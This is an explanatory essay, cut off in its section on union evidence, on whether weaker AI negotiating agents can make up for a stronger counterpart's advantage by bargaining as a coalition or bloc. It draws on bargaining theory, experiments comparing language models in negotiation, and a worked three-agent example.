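# Whether coalitions of weaker AI agents can offset a stronger agent's advantage in negotiation

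## What is being divided, and what makes an agent the weaker one

AI agents, programs that run on a large language model and act for a person or a firm, now negotiate prices and contracts with one another. Suppose a manufacturer buys a part through an agent that runs on one of the strongest models on the market. Two small suppliers make the part, and each has a cheaper, weaker agent. If the suppliers' agents bargain separately, the buyer's agent may well get more than half of what the two sides gain by trading. Would the suppliers do better if their agents negotiated together and sold jointly or not at all? Joining forces does not by itself make either agent better at negotiating, so the answer is less clear than the example of trade unions suggests.

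The case is close to existing practice. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026), and other large buyers have similar systems.

### Surplus and fallback

The first case has one supplier, which could sell the part elsewhere for 60. The part is worth 100 to the buyer, so any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal. A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no deal, which is 60 for the supplier and nothing for the buyer. Negotiation teachers call this a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The *surplus* is the total the parties gain from a deal compared with their fallbacks, which here is 40.

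*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models negotiate business-school cases, formally defines the surplus and each party's share of it. If an agreement is worth $u_i$ to party $i$ and its fallback is worth $b_i$, the party gains $u_i - b_i$. The surplus is the sum of these gains, and a party's share is its gain divided by that sum. At a price of 80, each side gains 20, an even split. At 76, the supplier gains 16 and the buyer 24, so the supplier's share is 40 percent.

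When the parties negotiate delivery dates, volumes and warranties as well as price, they can increase the surplus by trading concessions on points that matter more to one side than to the other. A smaller share is therefore not always a loss. If the supplier gets 40 percent of a surplus of 50, it receives 20, the same as it would from half of 40. A skilled counterpart that finds a better contract can take most of the improvement and still leave the weaker side no worse off than an equal would have.

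### Putting a number on skill

John Nash's standard formula for dividing a surplus picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. When the parties can divide the surplus freely, as they can with money, this gives an even split, because Nash assumed that the labels on the players make no difference. Ehud Kalai dropped that assumption in 1977. As *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) recounts, he showed that the solution then maximises a weighted product, in which each gain is raised to its own positive power and the powers add up to one. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) also credits John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1972) with such a generalisation, and treats the weights as a measure of bargaining power.

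With two parties the result is simple. Let an agreement be worth $V$ in total, let the fallbacks be $d_1$ and $d_2$, and let party 1 have weight $w$ and party 2 weight $1-w$. The solution maximises

$$(x_1 - d_1)^{w}\,(x_2 - d_2)^{1-w} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 = V.$$

Write $G = V - d_1 - d_2$ for the surplus and $g$ for party 1's gain. Taking logarithms, the task is to maximise $w \ln g + (1-w)\ln(G-g)$. The slope is zero where $w/g = (1-w)/(G-g)$, which gives $g = wG$. Hence

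$$x_1 = d_1 + w\,(V - d_1 - d_2).$$

Each side gets its fallback plus its weight times the surplus. If the surplus is 40, a supplier with a fallback of 60 and a weight of 0.4 gets 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), which uses the formula to set patent licence fees, describes it as the parties first granting each other their fallbacks and then splitting the rest by bargaining strength.

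The weight can stand in for skill only if something outside the formula determines it. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) objects that the weighted solution is meaningless without a rule for assigning weights, since some choice of weights will reproduce any efficient division. That is right, so a weight of 0.4 inferred from an agent's 40 percent share can't explain why the agent got that share.

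Zhu and colleagues offer the kind of rule needed to answer the objection. They had 13 models negotiate against one another and gave each model $i$ a single skill number $\theta_i$. To calculate model $i$'s expected share against model $j$, they take the difference $\theta_i - \theta_j$, add corrections for speaking order and for each side's role in the scenario, and use a logistic (S-shaped) curve to convert the total into a share between 0 and 1. They fit all the negotiations together, so that an easy role is not mistaken for skill and each model has the same skill number against every opponent. With no advantage from role or speaking order, an expected share of 0.4 corresponds to a skill gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 on their scale.

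### Capability and bargaining position

An agent can do badly in the formula because its weight is low or because its fallback is poor. *Capability* is the agent's skill at negotiating, which includes finding good deals, reading the other side and holding firm. *Bargaining position* is what the situation gives an agent regardless of its skill, including its fallback, its patience and how easily the other side can replace it.

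Suppose the supplier with weight 0.4 finds another customer who will pay 70. Its fallback rises from 60 to 70, the surplus shrinks to 30, and the price becomes 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 82. An equally matched negotiator without the second customer would have got 80. The supplier's agent is no better at negotiating and still takes 40 percent of the surplus, so a study that recorded only shares would miss the supplier's gain of 6.

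Patience works in a similar way. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two perfectly rational parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. If the buyer keeps a fraction $\delta_B$ of the value from one round to the next and the seller keeps $\delta_S$, a buyer who makes the first offer takes $(1-\delta_S)/(1-\delta_B\delta_S)$ of the surplus. That share is about 94 percent when $\delta_B = 0.9$ and $\delta_S = 0.4$, and about 16 percent when the two values are swapped.

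Liang and Xu had language models play a bargaining game of this type. Both sides had fallbacks of zero and were told how patient each side was. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experimental factors explained, and capability, the buyer's level of demand and the right to make the first offer accounted for the rest. Those factors match the part of the experiment in which each model bargained against a copy of itself, so the 90 percent figure apparently measures how much bargaining position affects the split between equally capable agents, and does not compare the effect of patience with that of a gap in skill. Liang and Xu also chose large differences in patience, up to 0.9 against 0.4, and smaller differences would presumably have explained less.

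They also note that the boundary between the two concepts is unclear. A firm's real cost of waiting is part of its position. But the firm can instruct its agent to act as if waiting cost more or less than it does, and that instruction is a tactic available to a firm in any position.

### What joining together changes

A *coalition* is two or more agents that coordinate what they offer, accept or refuse. The coordination can be loose, as when two suppliers agree on a minimum price but sign separate contracts. A *bloc* is a coalition that bargains as a single party, so the other side deals with all its members or none.

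Forming a bloc changes position directly. A buyer that disliked one supplier's terms could previously turn to the other, but now it loses both if it refuses. The bloc doesn't by itself improve anyone's skill, and it may still bargain with the same weight of 0.4 that its members had alone. Skill changes only if the members pool what they know or let a better negotiator speak for them. Whether a coalition can make up for a stronger opponent depends on both effects, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

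In a *homogeneous group*, all the agents run on the same model or have equal capability, so there is no better negotiator to choose. A *heterogeneous group* mixes agents of different capability, such as one strong agent and several weak ones. Two suppliers using the same cheap model form a homogeneous coalition, and adding the manufacturer's agent makes the group heterogeneous.

Pooling knowledge may also help less than it seems. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that language-model agents often work out the other side's preferences early and accurately but then fail to use them. They tend to accommodate the other side instead of making each concession conditional on one in return. If that is the usual weakness, two agents that compare notes on the buyer learn little, because each had already worked out the buyer's preferences. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and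 colleagues (2026) treat the number of agents a user can run as a source of advantage separate from their quality. They argue that several limited agents may outperform a more advanced one, especially when they differ in model, prompts or tools, but that near-identical agents increasingly duplicate each other's work. The research they cite for this concerns complex tasks in general, so it may not apply to bargaining against an opponent.

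### An example with three agents

A simple numerical example is enough to distinguish skill from position. In it, a strong agent, S, can make a deal with either of two weak agents, A and B, or with both.

| Who reaches agreement | Total value |
|---|---|
| S and A | $v_1 = 8$ |
| S and B | $v_1 = 8$ |
| S, A and B | $v_2 = 10$ |
| A and B without S | 0 |

Every agent's fallback is zero, so nobody gets anything if nobody agrees. In any two-party bargain with S, a weak agent gets $w = 0.4$ of the gain, while an agent as strong as S would get 0.5.

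The first deal is worth 8 to the parties and the second adds only 2. A and B are therefore *substitutes*, meaning that a deal with just one of them produces most of the surplus, as with two suppliers of the same bolt. They would be *complements* if S needed them both, for example if $v_1$ were zero and $v_2$ still 10, as with the makers of a lock and of its only key.

Even with zero fallbacks, S has an advantage over A because S can turn to B while they bargain, and A has nobody else to turn to. How much S gains from this depends on whether A and B act separately or as a bloc. The bloc's bargaining weight is a separate factor, and might be 0.4, the same as each would have alone, or nearer 0.5 if joining together also made A and B more skilled. Comparing the weak agents' payoffs at 0.4 and at 0.5 shows how much they lose by being less skilled, and comparing their payoffs apart and together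 at the same weight shows how much they gain by forming a bloc.

### How studies rank capability

The value of $w$ isn't known for real agents, so most studies start from a general measure of how good a model is and then look at how it bargains. The simplest measure is the model's place in its developer's product range. Liang and Xu classified nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as flagship, mid-tier or baseline.

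A finer measure is a model's rating on LMArena, a public website now called Arena. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) uses these ratings to compare more than 30 models in negotiation games with up to ten agents. Visitors to the site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players (Arena, *FAQ*). On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of these votes. The votes are noisy, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer could exploit the noise by entering many variants of one model, which raises the chance that one ranks high by luck.

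Even an accurate rating of this kind would measure which answers people prefer rather than how well an agent negotiates. An agent that pleases its readers may give in too early. Sharp and colleagues similarly point out that an agent's disposition, meaning its behavioural tendencies, can help in one task and do harm in another, as aggression can in negotiation and customer service respectively.

General ability and bargaining skill were closely correlated in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), whose composite negotiation score had a correlation of 0.93 with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Newer data are more mixed. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on ten games, including a bargaining game in which each side's valuations are private. The five best models overall are also the five best at bargaining, in a different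 order, but the rankings diverge lower down. Claude Opus 5 is 8th overall and 30th at bargaining, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning is 32nd overall and 10th at bargaining. These gaps appear even though the bargaining game makes up a tenth of the overall rating. Both papers' results can hold if the two abilities rise together over a wide range of models but diverge among models of middling or similar strength. The bargaining rating counts only wins, draws and losses, so it doesn't measure how large a share the winner took.

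The developer matters too. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Alibaba's flagship, a highly capable model by tier, was the weakest seller against the flagships of the other two companies. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that more advanced models tend to earn more, but that each keeps its own recognisable strategy instead of converging on a single rational one.

Finally, ratings are given to models, but the negotiating party is an agent, which is a model together with its instructions and supporting software. When Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked the state of the talks and planned each round, the model ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th of 13 in negotiations over several issues, while the strongest models gained little. Two suppliers' agents may therefore differ considerably in skill even if they run on the same model and so have the same rating. If these errors in measuring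 an agent's skill are roughly random, they weaken the correlation between ratings and results, so a study that relies on ratings will tend to understate how much skill matters.

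## What a weaker agent loses when it bargains alone

The most direct way to measure what a weaker agent costs its owner is to have the same person sell the same thing through a good agent and a poor one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came close to this with 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and the answers went into the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents listed goods, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without asking their owners for approval. The owners later met and handed over the goods.

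Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one after filling in a survey. Because chance decided who got which model, better goods or instructions are unlikely to explain a difference in results.

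### Prices and missed deals

Across the two mixed markets, 44 items sold through an Opus agent in one market and a Haiku agent in the other. Anthropic found that the Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. One broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same buyer, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. A second estimate uses all 782 sales in the four markets and accounts for which model represented each side. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers did, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are a noticeable share of a typical sale, since the median price was $12 and the mean about $20.

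The seller's and buyer's effects nearly cancel. The estimates imply that two Haiku agents would settle on a price only 23 cents different from the one two Opus agents would reach. These figures suggest that a Haiku agent loses money because its opponent is stronger, as expected if an agent's bargaining weight depends on the difference in skill between the two sides.

The dollar figures cover only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at picking opportunities. They don't translate directly into shares of the surplus, because $2.50 is a quarter of a $10 surplus but an eighth of a $20 one. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages mix different goods, and the gap is more than twice the one that remains when comparing like with like.

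Haiku's users also made about two fewer deals each than Opus's users. The real market had 186 deals among 69 people, and each deal involves two people, so the average person took part in about 5.4. Missing two deals is therefore a large loss, probably larger than losing a few dollars on each completed deal. The evidence on selling specifically is weaker. Opus agents sold about seven percentage points more of the goods they listed, but Anthropic reports that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

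The Opus agents probably took deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have won, and the market as a whole may have lost little. If the second all-Opus market closed about as many deals as the first, the published totals imply that the mixed markets closed about 205 each, no fewer than the all-Opus ones.

People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. The survey is less conclusive about how people judged their whole bundle of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If nobody could tell the models apart, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about a third of the time, but a real preference could also go undetected in a sample this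 small. Owners who don't notice a loss have no reason to look for coalition partners.

### Better models and better instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard did very little, so an owner probably can't make up for a weaker model that way. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices, the remaining effect was around $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

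Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, reached a similar result with books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to a trading floor to find them a better one. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report on the experiment, reports the sizes of both effects. Half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to see that everyone else got a book they liked too. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus raised an agent's score by about 0.12, six times as much.

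Part of even that small gap was voluntary, because cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian report that draws on the *Financial Times*.

When two people swap books, unlike when they haggle over a price, both can end up with something they prefer. The 0.12 could therefore come from finding better matches as well as from out-negotiating someone. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that knows so little about its owner's taste can lose a lot without anyone outwitting it, and it would not learn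 what its owner likes to read by joining a coalition.

Instructions can still affect results. Liang and Xu cite a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that held 182,812 negotiations, and the results suggested that their strategies were a central driver of outcomes. Realtid adds that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better there than cold and ruthless ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its own null result is in some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that the way people prompt an agent affects its performance. The most likely explanation is that a short request to be tough changes little, while instructions that someone has thought about and tested can change more.

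### A larger share or a larger total

When two agents haggle over one used bike, the surplus is fixed, and a skilled agent can gain only by getting a better price or by closing a deal that would otherwise fail. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, the surplus depends on the contract. A buyer and a seller must agree on a quantity as well as a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. If they settle on the wrong quantity, they waste some of the possible surplus. Researchers can therefore measure *efficiency*, the fraction of the greatest possible surplus that the contract delivers, separately from the buyer's share of what it delivers.

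Liang and Xu calculated how much each feature of the experiment contributed to the variation in efficiency and in the buyer's share. They added the features to a statistical model in every possible order and credited each with its average contribution. Capability accounted for 66 percent of the explained variation in efficiency but only 8 percent of that in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share but only 7 percent of that in efficiency. Liang and Xu conclude that capability affects how much value the agents create, while patience affects how they divide it.

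The 8 percent and the 90 percent both come from games between copies of the same model, where there was no skill gap. In such a test, capability would appear to have no effect on the split even if the split depended entirely on the difference in skill. These results therefore can't show that a weaker agent's problem is generally poor contracts rather than a small share.

The calculation also omits the deals in which weak agents did worst. Liang and Xu excluded contracts that left one side with a loss, because a share of the surplus has no clear meaning when one party's gain is negative. All the features together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in efficiency and 15 percent of the variation in shares. Capability alone explained about 5 percent of the total variation in efficiency and 1 percent in shares.

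In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with its mid-tier GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations, half with the flagship buying and half with it selling. Together with the games in which each model faced itself, these give the buyer's share for all four pairings of buyer and seller.

| Seller's model | Buyer runs on GPT-5.2 | Buyer runs on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
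| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The buyer's share of the total rises by 17 points, from 35.2 percent when GPT-5-mini buys from GPT-5.2 to 52.3 percent when the two models swap roles. As a seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average against GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 against GPT-5.2. The total itself hardly changed. Every mixed negotiation ended in a deal, and the mixed pairs reached 96.8 percent efficiency against 96.1 percent for the equal pairs, a difference well within chance. The stronger model's gain here therefore came almost entirely from the weaker model's share.

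The loss also depends heavily on whether the agent is buying or selling. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a seller running on GPT-5.2 keeps 62.1 percent of the surplus, while one running on GPT-5-mini keeps 47.7 percent, a loss of 14.4 points. A buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller loses only 2.7 points by using the weaker model. Liang and Xu link the stronger model's success as a seller to its willingness to hold out, noting that negotiations in which it sold lasted 0.43 rounds longer than those in which the weaker model sold. The 14.4-point loss is the relevant one for small suppliers that sell through cheap agents, but it comes from one pair of models by one developer and may not hold elsewhere.

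*The Illusion of Rationality* supports the view that more skilled bargainers get a larger share of the surplus. In its main price game, the part cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so any deal produced a surplus of 20. Each of six models played 20 games as buyer and 20 as seller against every model, including itself. The paper reports that only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Because the surplus was fixed, this lead must have come from better prices or fewer failed talks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently in the negotiations, so the gap in bargaining skill can be much wider than the gap in general ability.

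The weakest agents also sign contracts that lose money. In Liang and Xu's games between copies of the same model, 19.2 percent of the baseline models' negotiations ended with one party accepting a loss, although both sides were instructed to refuse such terms. The figure was 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. GPT-4o-mini (36.2 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 percent) account for nearly all of these failures. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that does reason, had a rate of 2.9 percent. Efficiency follows the same order with a smaller gap, at 98.9 percent for flagships and 91 percent for baseline models.

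Greater capability therefore brings different benefits at different skill levels. A firm that replaces a very weak agent with a competent one mainly avoids bad contracts and wasted surplus. When two competent agents differ in skill, little surplus is wasted, and the stronger agent's advantage is a larger share of the surplus. The two agents that did worst on bad contracts and waste are older models without reasoning, so a firm that buys a cheap agent today is more likely to lose by getting a smaller share.

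### A flagship can be the weaker side

An agent's price and rank are poor predictors of whether it will lose. Liang and Xu found that when models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91 percent.

Qwen3-Max seems to be a soft seller rather than a formidable buyer, since it kept only 27 percent of the surplus when selling to the other flagships. Google's Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly when it played itself, but against the other two companies' models it took 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the pair. That is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, even though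 every model in these matches was a flagship.

The models' recorded reasoning may help explain why their results differed. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming between 82 and 92 percent of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to answer with its cost plus a margin. Opening offers seem to matter. *The Illusion of Rationality* found correlations between the first proposal and the final price of about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was negotiating against itself, so the figures don't prove that a bolder opening would work on a different opponent. The differences between developers' models persisted when Liang and Xu restricted the agents to numerical offers, so persuasive language can't fully explain them.

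A supplier whose agent concedes too easily could address this weakness by changing vendors, which would be simpler than negotiating an alliance with a competitor. If it does ally with another supplier that uses the same model, both agents will have the same tendency to concede, and the alliance will not in itself correct it.

### Leverage that agents leave unused

A coalition that doesn't make its members more skilled negotiators can help them only by improving their bargaining position. This works only if agents respond to bargaining position, and they may not. *LLM Rationalis* (2025) reports that language models largely ignore their own leverage when they bargain.

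Liang and Xu's results are less stark. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13 percent of the surplus, but the models playing the buyer got 40 percent. When the buyer was much more patient, theory predicted about 91 percent, and they got 71. The buyer's share rose by 31 points between the two cases, compared with the predicted 78. The instructions made the task easier by stating both sides' patience as numbers. An agent that has to infer its leverage from a conversation may well use less of it.

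*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that the agents it studied understood the other side's preferences but accommodated them anyway. This suggests that an agent can know it is in a strong position and still concede as if it were in a weak one.

A buyer with many other suppliers will press that advantage less than theory predicts, so a weak supplier bargaining alone loses less from its poor position. For the same reason, it has less to gain when a coalition improves that position.

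Even in the mixed pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, though, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 percent when the seller was more patient to about 67 percent when the buyer was. That 40-point range is more than twice the 17-point difference from swapping the models. The patience settings were extreme, but the results show that a large enough change in position can outweigh a moderate gap in skill.

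### Which losses a coalition could repair

A supplier with a bargaining weight of 0.4 gains 16 from a surplus of 40, which is 4 less than an agent as skilled as the buyer would gain. If a bloc takes away an alternative that was worth 10 to the buyer, the surplus over the new fallbacks rises to 50. The supplier's 40 percent share is then 20, so it recovers the whole loss without getting any better at negotiating.

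For a general weight $w$ below one half and a surplus $G$, the skill gap costs $(0.5 - w)G$. Each unit by which the buyer's fallback falls adds $w$ to the supplier's gain, so the required fall is

$$\Delta = \frac{(0.5 - w)\,G}{w}.$$

A weaker agent needs its bloc to take more away from the buyer, because it has more to recover and captures less of each improvement. At a weight of 0.4, the buyer must lose a quarter of the original surplus, and at 0.3, two-thirds. If agents exploited a better position only two-fifths as well as the formula assumes, the 10 in the example would have to be 25. The two-fifths figure is a guess based on the patience results.

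Wasted surplus is harder to recover by forming a bloc, because a bloc with a better position but the same skill will still choose the wrong quantity. It may get a larger share of the smaller total, but only better negotiating restores the lost surplus. With loss-making contracts, a partner's agent might catch an error before anyone signs, or a bloc might commit all its members to one agent's mistake. A simpler remedy, which Liang and Xu recommend for weak models, is an automatic check that the contract makes a profit, which a firm can run without partners.

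The missing deals in Project Deal are the most difficult case for a coalition. Haiku agents may have lost them to Opus agents on the same side of the market. If so, buyers could have responded to a joint refusal by the Haiku sellers by dealing with the Opus sellers, and the Haiku sellers might have lost more sales. The Opus sellers would have had to join the refusal to leave buyers without an alternative.

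## The view that bargaining as a bloc makes up for weaker skill

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the people and firms that deal with a powerful firm can organise to check its power, as its competitors also do, and that its profits give them a reason to organise. He called this *countervailing power*, and his examples included trade unions facing large employers and retail chains buying from large manufacturers. By this argument, steelworkers can gain from organising even if they negotiate less well than the steel company's managers, because the company can no longer settle with them one at a time.

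If that is right, two suppliers with cheap AI agents may not need better ones. They could sell jointly and do better than two suppliers whose highly skilled agents compete with each other.

### Why separate sellers weaken one another

*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models when groups of workers gain by bargaining together. One firm must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who decide before the bargaining starts whether to organise jointly or separately. They form a joint union if they are substitutes in production, and separate unions if they are complements.

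If either group can do most of the work, a strike by one does the firm little damage, so each group alone can bargain only over the small extra output it adds. A joint union can stop all production, so it bargains over everything the workers produce.

In a companion paper, *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (1988), Horn and Wolinsky study two competing firms that buy their inputs from suppliers. They find that bargaining over input prices significantly changes the incentives to merge. A merger can therefore be attractive or unattractive because of its effect on the negotiations, apart from any saving in running costs.

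Whether suppliers gain from bargaining as a bloc also depends on the form of the contract. Milliou and Petrakis (2005), in *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts*, show that suppliers to competing firms prefer to stay independent if they negotiate two-part tariffs, which combine a fixed fee with a price per unit. Horn and Wolinsky's suppliers negotiate only the unit price. Milliou and Petrakis's result limits the argument when several buyers compete, but it doesn't directly affect the simpler case of one strong buyer.

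### The example with three agents, solved

In the example from the first section, S can create a value of $v_1 = 8$ with either A or B alone and $v_2 = 10$ with both. All fallbacks are zero, and each weak agent has a weight of $w = 0.4$. These numbers are invented for illustration.

To solve the bargaining problem, we assume that each pair divides the gain from its own deal and takes the other deal as given. Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, likewise assumes that if one negotiation between a hospital and a supplier breaks down, the prices agreed in the others stay the same.

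Suppose first that A and B bargain separately, and that S pays them $t_A$ and $t_B$. With both deals, S keeps $v_2 - t_A - t_B$. If the talks with A fail, S still has its deal with B and keeps $v_1 - t_B$. Agreeing with A is therefore worth $v_2 - v_1 - t_A$ to S, and it is worth $t_A$ to A. The two of them are dividing only $v_2 - v_1$, so

$$t_A = w\,(v_2 - v_1) = 0.4 \times 2 = 0.8.$$

B gets the same. Together they receive 1.6, and S keeps 8.4.

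Now let A and B form a bloc. S can no longer fall back on a deal with one of them, so the two sides divide the full 10. The bloc receives

$$w\,v_2 = 0.4 \times 10 = 4,$$

or 2 for each member, and S keeps 6.

Two agents as skilled as S, each with a weight of 0.5, would get 1 each if they bargained separately, for a total of 2. The less skilled pair gets twice that total by bargaining as a bloc. Replacing both less skilled agents with ones as skilled as S would raise the pair's income by 0.4, while bargaining as a bloc raises it by 2.4.

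Weaker agents still get less because of the skill gap when they bargain as a bloc, since a bloc with a weight of 0.5 would get 5. The view is only that weak agents in a bloc can do better than strong agents bargaining separately.

### When the bloc pays, and when it offsets the skill gap

At any given level of skill, a bloc beats separate bargaining if $w v_2$ is larger than $2w(v_2 - v_1)$. The weight cancels out, which leaves

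$$v_1 > \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_2.$$

Bargaining as a bloc helps two weak agents, A and B, only if a deal with one of them is worth more than half as much as a deal with both. If it is worth less, A and B are complements, and they earn less as a bloc than they would separately.

To offset the skill gap, the bloc must also beat two separate agents of S's own skill, who would receive $2 \times 0.5 \times (v_2 - v_1)$, or simply $v_2 - v_1$. That requires

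$$w > 1 - \frac{v_1}{v_2},$$

which is 0.2 in the example. The table shows how the results change with $v_1$ when $v_2$ stays at 10.

| Value of a deal with one ($v_1$) | Weak agents apart, $w = 0.4$ | Equally skilled agents apart | Weak agents as a bloc, $w = 0.4$ | Weight the bloc needs to match equals apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
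| 6 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

When the two weak agents are perfect substitutes, they get nothing by selling separately, however skilled they are, so a bloc with any bargaining skill does better. As $v_1$ falls towards half of $v_2$, the bloc needs almost as much skill as S to match what two separate sellers as skilled as S would get. A bloc with a weight of 0.4 just matches them at $v_1 = 6$. Below that, bargaining as a bloc no longer makes up for the weaker skill, although the weak agents still gain by joining until $v_1$ falls to 5.

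Real agents would often exceed the 0.2 threshold. In Liang and Xu's mixed pairs, GPT-5-mini kept about 48 percent of the surplus as a seller and 35 percent as a buyer against GPT-5.2. These shares are only a rough guide to the weights because they partly reflect the role each side played. Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent when selling to rival flagships, so it would exceed 0.2 but not the higher threshold that would apply if $v_1$ were 7.

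A weight describes how agents split a deal they reach, but a bloc's talks can also fail, and then both members lose everything. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 AI agents through the same 1,800 simulated price negotiations against a programmed counterpart. The frontier models nearly always closed the deals that were possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they took. Among such models, then, the skill gap is mostly a difference in shares, which a bloc can offset.

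The formula also assumes that a bloc uses all of its new leverage. The patience experiments described earlier suggest that agents may use only about two-fifths of what theory predicts. If A and B captured two-fifths of the predicted gain of 2.4, their joint income would rise from 1.6 to 2.56, which is still more than 2 but by a much smaller margin.

### What happens if one deal fails

The doubling depends on B's price staying fixed if S and A fail to agree. In practice B would have good reason to ask for more, because S would have nobody else to deal with.

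The *Shapley value* takes B's stronger position into account. It gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join, of which the example has six. A contributes 8 in the one order where it joins S before B does (S, A, B), 2 in the two orders where S and B are both there before it, and nothing in the three orders where it arrives before S. A's average is (8 + 2 + 2)/6 = 2, and so is B's. Separately they get 4 in total, while a bloc with equal weight gets half of 10, which is 5.

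In general, the separate agents receive $(2v_2 - v_1)/3$ in total and the bloc receives $v_2/2$, so the bloc is better off when $v_1 > v_2/2$, as before. The rule for when to join therefore doesn't depend on the assumption about failed deals.

The size of the benefit depends on whether prices stay fixed or can be renegotiated after a breakdown. Grennan notes that Stole and Zwiebel (1996) derived a generalised Shapley value from a bargaining process in which a breakdown is final and everyone else can renegotiate at no cost. Solving the example that way with a weight of 0.4 gives the separate weak agents about 3 in total and the bloc 4. Two separate agents as skilled as S would also get 4, so the bloc exactly makes up for the skill gap. Under fixed prices, it earned twice as much as the skilled pair. The weight the bloc needs to match that pair therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

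It is unclear which assumption suits AI agents. Grennan thought that free renegotiation was unrealistic for hospital supplies. It is more realistic for software that can reopen a negotiation in seconds, provided that B's agent learns of the breakdown and has not already signed a binding contract. Fast, well-informed agents would then need a bloc less than the simple calculation suggests.

### Evidence from unions

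The best field evidence for the view would show a group gaining from a better bargaining position while its negotiators' skill stayed the same. A court ruling in Brazil came close to creating such a case. Employers had been able to put pressure on unions by phasing out the terms of a collective agreement once it expired. In September 2012, a labour court ruled that the terms would remain in force until the parties signed a new agreement. Unions with an active agreement on that date could now hold out with much less to lose. Unions that had no agreement in force and whose negotiations happened to be running late did not get the same benefit.

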